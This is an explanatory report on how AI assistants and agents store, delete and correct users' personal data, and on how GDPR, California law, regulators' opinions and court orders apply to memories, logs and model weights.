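By default, Claude doesn't store information about sensitive subjects. Users can turn on storage for them, and Claude then shows a notice each time it saves a sensitive entry. If they turn it off again, Claude deletes the sensitive entries it has already saved. The memory systems in BEMULA were bad at deleting a whole category like this, but it should be easier here because Claude has to recognize an entry as sensitive when it saves it. Claude won't save some things even if the user asks, including government ID numbers and financial account numbers, but door codes aren't on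 that list.

There is little independent evidence on whether the delete controls work. CJR reports that Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology tried them in July 2025 and found that systems sometimes deleted a memory on request and sometimes brought deleted memories back. Companies have since rebuilt their memory systems, so her findings may no longer hold.

### Files, connected apps and personal agents

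When an assistant can read a user's email and files, the user has more places to delete data from. If Alice uploaded a photo of her lease to ChatGPT, it may have saved the file to her Library, where it stays after she deletes the chat. Disconnecting her email account stops ChatGPT from reading new messages, but OpenAI keeps any email content already used in a chat until she deletes that chat. OpenAI also keeps browser memories from Atlas, its web browser, separate from ChatGPT's memories and gives them their own controls.

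Personal agents work in the background and may copy a whole inbox into a search index. ClawBeat's *Instinct’s powerful AI assistant is raising privacy and security concerns* (2026) reports that early testers of one such agent, Instinct, couldn't at first delete the Gmail data it had indexed, and that it kept summarizing their inboxes after they had disconnected them. The article is an AI-written summary of a TechCrunch report, so it is weak evidence. But the failure it describes is likely, because a developer can easily let users withdraw an agent's access to an account without also building a way to erase what the agent has already copied.

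Meta's agent, Muse, runs on a dedicated virtual machine in the company's cloud, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). A virtual machine is a simulated computer, usually with its own disk, so an agent working on one could leave a user's details in downloaded files, drafts and logs as well as in its memory. Users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can delete remembered details in the settings or by sending a message such as "Forget that I'm a vegan". For an agent with its own disk, any copies in its files would also have to be deleted.

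### Training on conversations

*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026) explains that talking to an assistant almost never changes its model directly. But a company can use stored conversations to train its next model, and no delete button removes what that model learns from them.

OpenAI may train on content from personal ChatGPT accounts when the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on. By default, it doesn't train on content from business, education or healthcare workspaces. For personal accounts, the setting covers "chats and remembered information", so if Alice deletes a chat containing her door code but overlooks the saved memory, the code could still end up in training data.

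Opting out of training appears to affect only future conversations. *How Long Does ChatGPT Remember My Data?* (2025), a user's post on OpenAI's forum, describes the setting as covering future conversations, and the software company Char adds on its blog that data already used for training stays in the training set. Both accounts are second-hand, but an opt-out probably doesn't affect older models, because OpenAI would have to retrain them or use approximate unlearning each time somebody changed the setting.

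If a company trains a new model every few months, a user who regrets a message has some chance of deleting it before the next training run. Cursor retrains Composer on live use as often as every five hours, which leaves much less time. OpenAI and Anthropic allow themselves 30 days to erase a chat, and a model retrained every five hours could go through 144 versions in that time. If each version starts from the previous one, whatever the first learned from a session can carry over to all the others, even if the company erases the session on time. The user's only reliable protection is to opt out before the session starts.

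Training with OpenClaw-RL is easier to undo in one respect, because nobody else depends on a personal agent's model. The user could restore a copy of the weights saved before the unwanted conversation, but the agent would lose what it had learned since.

According to ClawBeat's summary, Instinct's terms gave the company a "perpetual and irrevocable" licence to train on users' material. Under such terms, deleting a message would not withdraw the permission to train on it.

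### What mem0 keeps

Many smaller products run on open-source memory software, so anyone can read the code to see what the delete function does. Ameur and colleagues found that version 2.2.1 of mem0 copies deleted memories into a history table. That table is in a second database, which is stored in plain text and also holds the raw messages.

Developers may want the history to find out why an agent's memory of a customer changed. The stored messages can undo a deletion in another way, because Mem0 includes the last ten when it extracts new facts. If Alice gave the code in one of them, the model could extract it again.

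Ameur and colleagues kept the history only in working memory, which is cleared when the program stops. Other developers could clear both the history and the stored messages with every deletion, then compact the database file so that none of the old text remains in its free pages.

The finding applies to version 2.2.1, and other versions may behave differently. A developer can check in a few minutes by saving a memory that contains a made-up code, deleting the memory through mem0, and searching every database file for the code.

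## What the law requires when someone asks for erasure or correction

Companies design their own delete controls, but in many places the law also gives people a right to have data about them erased or corrected. The most detailed rules are in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. They fit an agent's stored notes fairly well, but regulators disagree about whether the rules apply to model weights.

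### Articles 16, 17 and 19

The GDPR protects *personal data*, meaning any information about a person who can be identified. Most of its duties fall on the *controller*, the organization that decides why and how to use the data. For a consumer assistant, the controller is normally the company that runs it.

Article 16 lets people have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed. Article 17 lets them have data erased, but only on one of six grounds. *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), a survey of how organizations handle erasure requests, lists these grounds. The survey comes from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. The examples show how each ground might apply to an agent.

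| Ground for erasure | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller no longer needs the data for its original purpose | Alice has moved, and her agent still has the old door code |
| The person withdraws consent, and the controller has no other legal basis | Alice agreed to let the agent store health details and changes her mind |
| The person successfully objects to the use of the data | Alice objects to the company training on her chats |
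| The controller used the data unlawfully | The agent saved a visitor's illness without any legal basis |
| EU or national law requires erasure | A national law sets a deadline for deleting job applications |
| The data came from an online service's use of a child's consent | A teenager regrets what a homework assistant remembers |

The controller can refuse if it needs the data for one of five purposes: freedom of expression, a duty or public task under EU or national law, public health, archiving and research, or legal claims. Technical difficulty is not one of them. If someone burgled Alice's house and she blamed the agent for leaking the code, the company could keep the log of who received the code to defend itself against a legal claim.

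The controller has one month to respond and can take up to two more months for a complicated request, if it tells the person about the delay. OpenAI and Anthropic allow themselves 30 days to delete chats, which fits within the first month.

Article 19 requires the controller to tell everyone who received the data that it has been corrected or erased, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If the controller made the data public, Article 17 also requires it to take reasonable steps to inform others who are using the data.

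### Applying the articles to the door code

Alice's code is personal data because the company can link it to her account and her home. She could argue that the company no longer needs it. If the company relies on her consent to keep it, she could instead withdraw that consent.

Her request covers her message and also the summary, the fact and the profile entry, even if she doesn't know they exist. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an examiner's comments on an exam script are the candidate's personal data. A model's notes about a user are hard to distinguish from such comments.

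The legal scope of the request differs from the lineage closure. Article 17 covers the code wherever the company holds it, but it doesn't require the company to delete a note about her dentist just because the model had the code in its context when writing it. It also doesn't clearly require the company to delete other messages from which someone could work out the code.

If Alice changes the lock, the profile entry "Alice's door code is 74200" becomes inaccurate, and Article 16 lets her have it corrected. A dated log showing that she gave that code in January is still accurate. The court in *Nowak* similarly explained that accuracy depends on the purpose of the data, so exam candidates can't use the right to correction to fix their wrong answers. Alice would need Article 17 to have the old code removed from the log.

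The GDPR is less useful when a user withdraws an instruction. It gives Alice no general right to have her agent obey her, although she could argue under Article 16 that a record of her wishes is inaccurate if it leaves out the withdrawal. The GDPR gives users no rights over a bad lesson that contains no personal data, such as Composer's habit of making broken tool calls.

Article 19 would require the company to notify any firm that hosts its search index. It is less clear whether the company must also notify the cleaner, who got the code in a text from the agent, because Alice arguably disclosed the code herself.

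If Alice runs the agent on her own computer for purely personal or household purposes, the GDPR exempts her from the duties of a controller. Companies that supply the model or other services to her agent still have duties for any data they receive.

### People who never used the agent

Suppose Alice also tells her agent that the cleaner has a back injury and can't carry the shopping upstairs. The note is the cleaner's personal data too, even though the cleaner has never used the agent or agreed to anything. The GDPR protects health data more strictly, so the company would need a specific exception to store the note lawfully. The cleaner therefore has a good case for erasure, probably a better one than Alice has for her own code.

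Using the right is much harder. The cleaner has no account or memory page and probably doesn't know the note exists. If the cleaner writes to the company, its staff have to search other people's private conversations for someone who may appear only as "the cleaner". Even confirming that the note exists would reveal what Alice told her agent.

The company might also argue that it only stores the note on Alice's behalf, which would make it a *processor*, an organization that handles data on someone else's instructions. The household exemption could then mean that nobody has to answer the cleaner's request. This argument is weaker if the company itself decides what the agent remembers, or if it trains its models on the conversation.

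Deleting the note also affects Alice, because her agent may then ask the cleaner to carry the shopping next week. One sentence in an agent's memory often concerns two people with different wishes, and Article 17 has no specific rule for this.

### Whether model weights contain personal data

If a company has trained a model on Alice's conversations, her rights depend on whether the weights count as personal data.

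The data protection authority of Hamburg argued in a July 2024 discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, that these models don't store personal data. A language model splits text into tokens, often only fragments of words, and training turns the relations between tokens into numbers called weights. On this view, no token or weight holds information about a particular person. The authority didn't accept a model's ability to produce personal data as proof that it stores any, partly because extracting training data can take disproportionate effort.

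The authority therefore concluded that nobody could demand erasure from the model itself, though people could still exercise their rights over the training data, the messages they send to a system and the answers it produces. It also concluded that unlawful training doesn't in itself make using the finished model unlawful.

In its Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB (2024) took a different approach that December. It looked at what someone could get out of a model rather than at how the model stores it. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if two likelihoods are both insignificant:

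- that someone could extract training data about people directly from the model
- that its answers would reveal such data, whether or not the user intended this

National authorities make the assessment case by case and have to consider every method that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

The EDPB has the better argument on storage. A compressed file still holds the names in it, even if no single byte contains a readable name. Hamburg's view is more persuasive for details that appeared only once in a model's training data, because there may be no practical way to extract them. The same model could therefore be much more likely to output a celebrity's birthplace than Alice's door code.

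The EDPB's test is hard to apply, though, because compression or brief retraining can bring out a fact that a model doesn't reveal in ordinary use. The opinion also sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant".

National authorities have mostly worked from the EDPB's opinion since then. France's authority, the CNIL (2025), takes the opinion to mean that the GDPR often applies to models trained on personal data, because they can memorize that data. The CNIL planned further guidance for 2026 on models that aren't anonymous, according to Digital Watch's *French data protection authority sets out 2026 GDPR and AI guidance agenda*.

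Later court rulings are relevant to the dispute but don't settle it. In *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), the Court of Justice considered comments that an EU agency had passed to a consulting firm with codes in place of names. It held that whether such data is personal can depend on whether the organization holding it can identify the people. The EDPB included this principle in draft guidelines in July 2026, as Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains. If the same reasoning applies to model weights, a model could be personal data for the company that still has the chat logs but not for a hobbyist who downloads it.

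Two copyright rulings from November 2025 reached opposite conclusions about whether an AI model contains copies of its training data. A Munich court found that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics, because simple prompts produced the lyrics nearly word for word. The High Court in London found that the weights of an image generator, Stable Diffusion, did not store copies of its training pictures. The cases involved different models and laws, and neither court decided what counts as personal data.

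### What a person could demand from the model

On Hamburg's view, Alice could have her conversations removed from the training data and could object if the model gave out her code, but the company wouldn't have to change the weights. If the model does contain personal data, Articles 16 and 17 apply to it, and the company has to decide how to comply.

The most reliable way to remove someone's data from a model is to retrain it without that data, and Graßhoff and colleagues describe a disagreement over whether people can insist on this. The legal scholars Juliussen and colleagues argue that they can, because full retraining is the only method with a proven guarantee. They overlook SISA and the other exact methods, which also guarantee removal, although a company has to set those up before training. The CNIL holds that retraining costs so much that a company may in principle reject the request.

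The wording of the GDPR gives some support to Juliussen and colleagues. Article 19 makes an exception for disproportionate effort, while Article 17 has no such exception for the erasure itself. But the GDPR's introduction also recognizes the freedom to conduct a business and requires a balance between rights. Retraining a large model because one person regrets a message would be extreme, and a court would probably look for a way to avoid it.

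A company might also claim that it can't find Alice in the weights. The CNIL accepts that controllers generally can't identify a particular person inside a model today. Graßhoff and colleagues warn that this could become a "dangerous loophole" if authorities read it too broadly. Article 11 of the GDPR narrows the loophole by letting people supply extra information that identifies them. If Alice shows the company a prompt that makes the model produce her code, the company can hardly say it can't find her data.

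That leaves approximate unlearning and output filters. Graßhoff and colleagues consider unlearning the most feasible approach, although its verification is weak and it can damage the model. They see filters mainly as an emergency measure for when every other option is disproportionate.

In July 2026 the EDPB published draft guidelines on collecting training data from websites, *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). According to Privacy World's *Regulating the irreversible* (2026), the EDPB acknowledges in the draft that developers can't easily make a model unlearn something today, but the draft's requirements don't always take this into account. Revera's *EDPB Opens Public Consultation on Web Scraping Guidelines for Generative AI* lists unlearning among the draft's safeguards for sensitive data collected by accident.

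Agents that keep learning make compliance even harder, because a valid request about one version of a model affects all the later ones. Other companies may also have adapted the model for their own products. Graßhoff and colleagues call these copies "models in the dark" because the person asking for erasure usually has no way to know they exist. Article 19 could require the original company to notify the others, but companies often know only their direct customers.

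### How organizations handle requests

Erasing data on request is already difficult with ordinary databases. In the EDPB's coordinated survey, 32 authorities examined how organizations handled erasure requests during 2025, and 764 controllers responded. Almost two thirds of the authorities rated compliance as "average".

Half of the authorities were concerned about backups. Many controllers had no specific procedure for them and waited for a new backup to overwrite the old one. Many also excluded backups from erasure requests by default without giving a reason. The EDPB accepts that editing a backup isn't always advisable, since its purpose is to survive an accident or an attack. In that case, the controller should record erasure requests and apply them again to any system it restores. OpenClaw's tombstones do much the same for an agent's memory. The EDPB hasn't settled what "without undue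 delay" means for backups and may issue guidance.

Many controllers also anonymized data instead of deleting it, often to keep using it for statistics. This is acceptable if nobody can identify the person afterwards. But some controllers only masked part of the data or replaced names with codes, which doesn't meet the GDPR's requirements. Whether anyone can still identify the person is also a question for the de-identified chats that OpenAI may keep.

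Two other mistakes in the survey would be easy to repeat with agents. Some controllers equated closing an account with erasing the data, and one thought that requests did not cover personal data in emails.

The survey provides little direct evidence about AI companies. More than half of the responses came from public bodies. Many authorities made participation voluntary, and fewer than a tenth of the 7,943 controllers contacted responded. Most respondents had received no erasure requests in the previous two years, so their procedures had rarely been tested in practice.

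### The French note on agents

In July 2026 the CNIL and CIANum, a French advisory council on AI and digital technology, published *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles*, one of the few official texts about agent memory. It is exploratory, as Martin, Coulouvrat and Helloco point out in *The French National Data Protection Authority and the AI and Digital Council* (2026), and creates no new obligations.

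The CNIL and CIANum take the position that the GDPR applies fully to agents, but that its rights are hard to use when data moves between several agents, memories and outside services. People may not know which agent collected a piece of information, where it ended up or whom to ask. It then becomes hard to correct or erase the data completely and traceably. In one example, a user deletes a sensitive file from a folder shared with an agent but can't easily check that the file's contents are gone from all the agent's memories. If they aren't, the agent may use them again.

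The note proposes several changes to the design of agents:

- Give each agent its own memory, with no automatic access to the others' memories.
- Use separate sessions for separate purposes.
- Limit the size of each memory, and let entries expire or give way to newer ones.
- Compare the agents' memories to find outdated or conflicting data.
- Let users trace which data, agents and outside services took part in each task.

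Separate memories would make deletion easier, since fewer derived memories would mix one subject with another. Expiry would help remove memories that users don't know about, but an agent that forgets on a schedule also loses useful lessons. The proposal to compare memories conflicts somewhat with the proposal to isolate them, because the comparison software needs access to all of them. The note also says that the system deletes an agent's working context when a task ends, but many agents, including OpenClaw, first save that context in logs or summaries.

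The CNIL and CIANum don't claim to have solved the problem, and they suggest that the EDPB write recommendations specifically for companies that develop or use agents.

### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Parliament still has to agree on its own, which Rudl expects in February 2027 (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). The two sides can negotiate a final text only after that, so the existing rules still apply.

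The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, which could have taken more coded data outside the GDPR. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states rejected this. But they do want to let companies train AI on personal data without consent, on the basis of a "legitimate interest", as long as people have a right to object. Objecting before training would help Alice much more than objecting afterwards.

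Another part of the Commission's proposal covers sensitive data, such as information about health or religion, that a company finds in its training data or model despite trying to keep it out. The company would have to remove the data or, if that took disproportionate effort, prevent it from appearing in outputs or reaching other parties (text reproduced by the Council of European Dentists; CED, 2026). The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes the Commission's main example, in which a model has memorized the data and removing it would mean re-engineering the model.

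This would make suppression a lawful substitute for erasure in those cases. The rule is realistic given the limits of unlearning, but it would also reduce the pressure on companies to build models from which they can remove data. It would cover the cleaner's back injury but not Alice's door code, which isn't sensitive data in the legal sense. The member states have added safeguards on sensitive data, so the final wording may differ.

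### California

The United States has no general federal right to erasure, but several states have created one. The California Consumer Privacy Act lets residents ask larger businesses to delete or correct their personal information. A business has 45 days to respond and can take another 45. It must also tell its service providers to delete the information.

California's rules are more definite than Europe's on the two problems in the EDPB survey. A business can leave data in a backup until it restores the backup or next uses it for a commercial purpose. It can also comply by de-identifying the data instead of erasing it.

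The right to deletion is also narrower in that it covers only information the business collected *from* the person who asks. Alice can ask a company to delete the code she typed, but the cleaner, who gave the company nothing, has no right to have Alice's note about the injury deleted. It is doubtful whether the right covers conclusions an agent drew about Alice from other sources.

A 2024 California amendment, in force since January 2025, addresses the question that divided Hamburg and the EDPB. It says that personal information can exist in compressed or encrypted files and in "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". California's rule therefore also depends on what a system can produce, but the amendment doesn't explain how to delete personal information from a model. A company might argue that a system with a good output filter is no longer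 "capable" of producing the information.

### Orders to destroy models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has gone further and required companies to destroy whole models. In 2021 it settled a case against Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app. The FTC accused the company of misleading users about face recognition and of keeping the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts, despite promising to delete them. Everalbum had to delete those photos and any models or algorithms it had developed with users' photos.

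A 2022 settlement required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms built with data its app had collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million in a case about its Alexa voice assistant. According to the FTC, when parents asked Amazon to delete their children's recordings, it kept written transcripts of them. An agent that deletes Alice's message but keeps the summary fails in the same way.

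Destroying a model avoids the uncertainty of unlearning, because nobody has to show that the weights no longer retain any influence from the deleted data. But it also destroys everything useful that the model learned from other people. If a company trains each version from the previous one, an order against an early version could extend to every later version.

These orders came from settlements with the government, so they set no binding precedent, and individuals can't demand such an order themselves. They punish companies for obtaining or keeping data wrongly. If Alice willingly gave an agent her code and later changed her mind, the company would have done nothing wrong unless it then broke the law or its own promises.

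In Europe, the EDPB's 2024 opinion similarly allows an authority to order a company that developed a model with unlawfully processed data to erase part of the dataset. If that isn't possible, the authority can order it to erase the whole dataset or the model, provided the measure is proportionate.

### When a court orders a company to keep deleted chats

A legal duty to preserve evidence can override a user's request to delete data. In May 2025, a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep all ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. The order came in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* and other publishers, who argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls might delete the evidence. The order applied even when users had asked for deletion or privacy laws required it. It covered consumer accounts but not ChatGPT Enterprise accounts or business customers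 whose contracts provided for no data retention.

OpenAI objected, and a second judge upheld the order in June. The duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved. In a separate dispute in the same litigation, the court required OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million de-identified chats, and the second judge upheld that decision in January 2026.

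For European users, the order created a conflict of laws. Article 17 allows a company to keep data to meet a legal duty, but the duty must come from EU law or the law of an EU member state, not from an American court order. OpenAI could have relied instead on the exception for legal claims, but that covers only data necessary for the claims, and it is hard to see why a copyright case would need Alice's message about her door.

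The order affected people who had no part in the lawsuit and had used the delete button correctly. A company can't rule out such an order. The only data a preservation order can't cover is data the company never stored or has already destroyed.

### Italy's fine on OpenAI

Italy's data protection authority temporarily blocked ChatGPT in March 2023. To restore the service a month later, OpenAI gave people ways to object to training on their data and to have inaccurate information about them erased. Article 16 of the GDPR also gives people a right to correction, but OpenAI told the authority that correcting such information was technically impossible at the time.

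In December 2024 the authority announced a fine of 15 million euros against OpenAI. It found that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis, had not informed people properly, had failed to report a data breach and had no adequate age checks. It also ordered a six-month public information campaign. It did not order OpenAI to retrain or delete a model.

OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome has since set the fine aside, so the original decision can no longer serve as a precedent for the claim that OpenAI trained its models unlawfully. Even if it had been upheld, it would have been of limited use to someone like Alice, because a fine goes to the state and leaves the model's weights unchanged.
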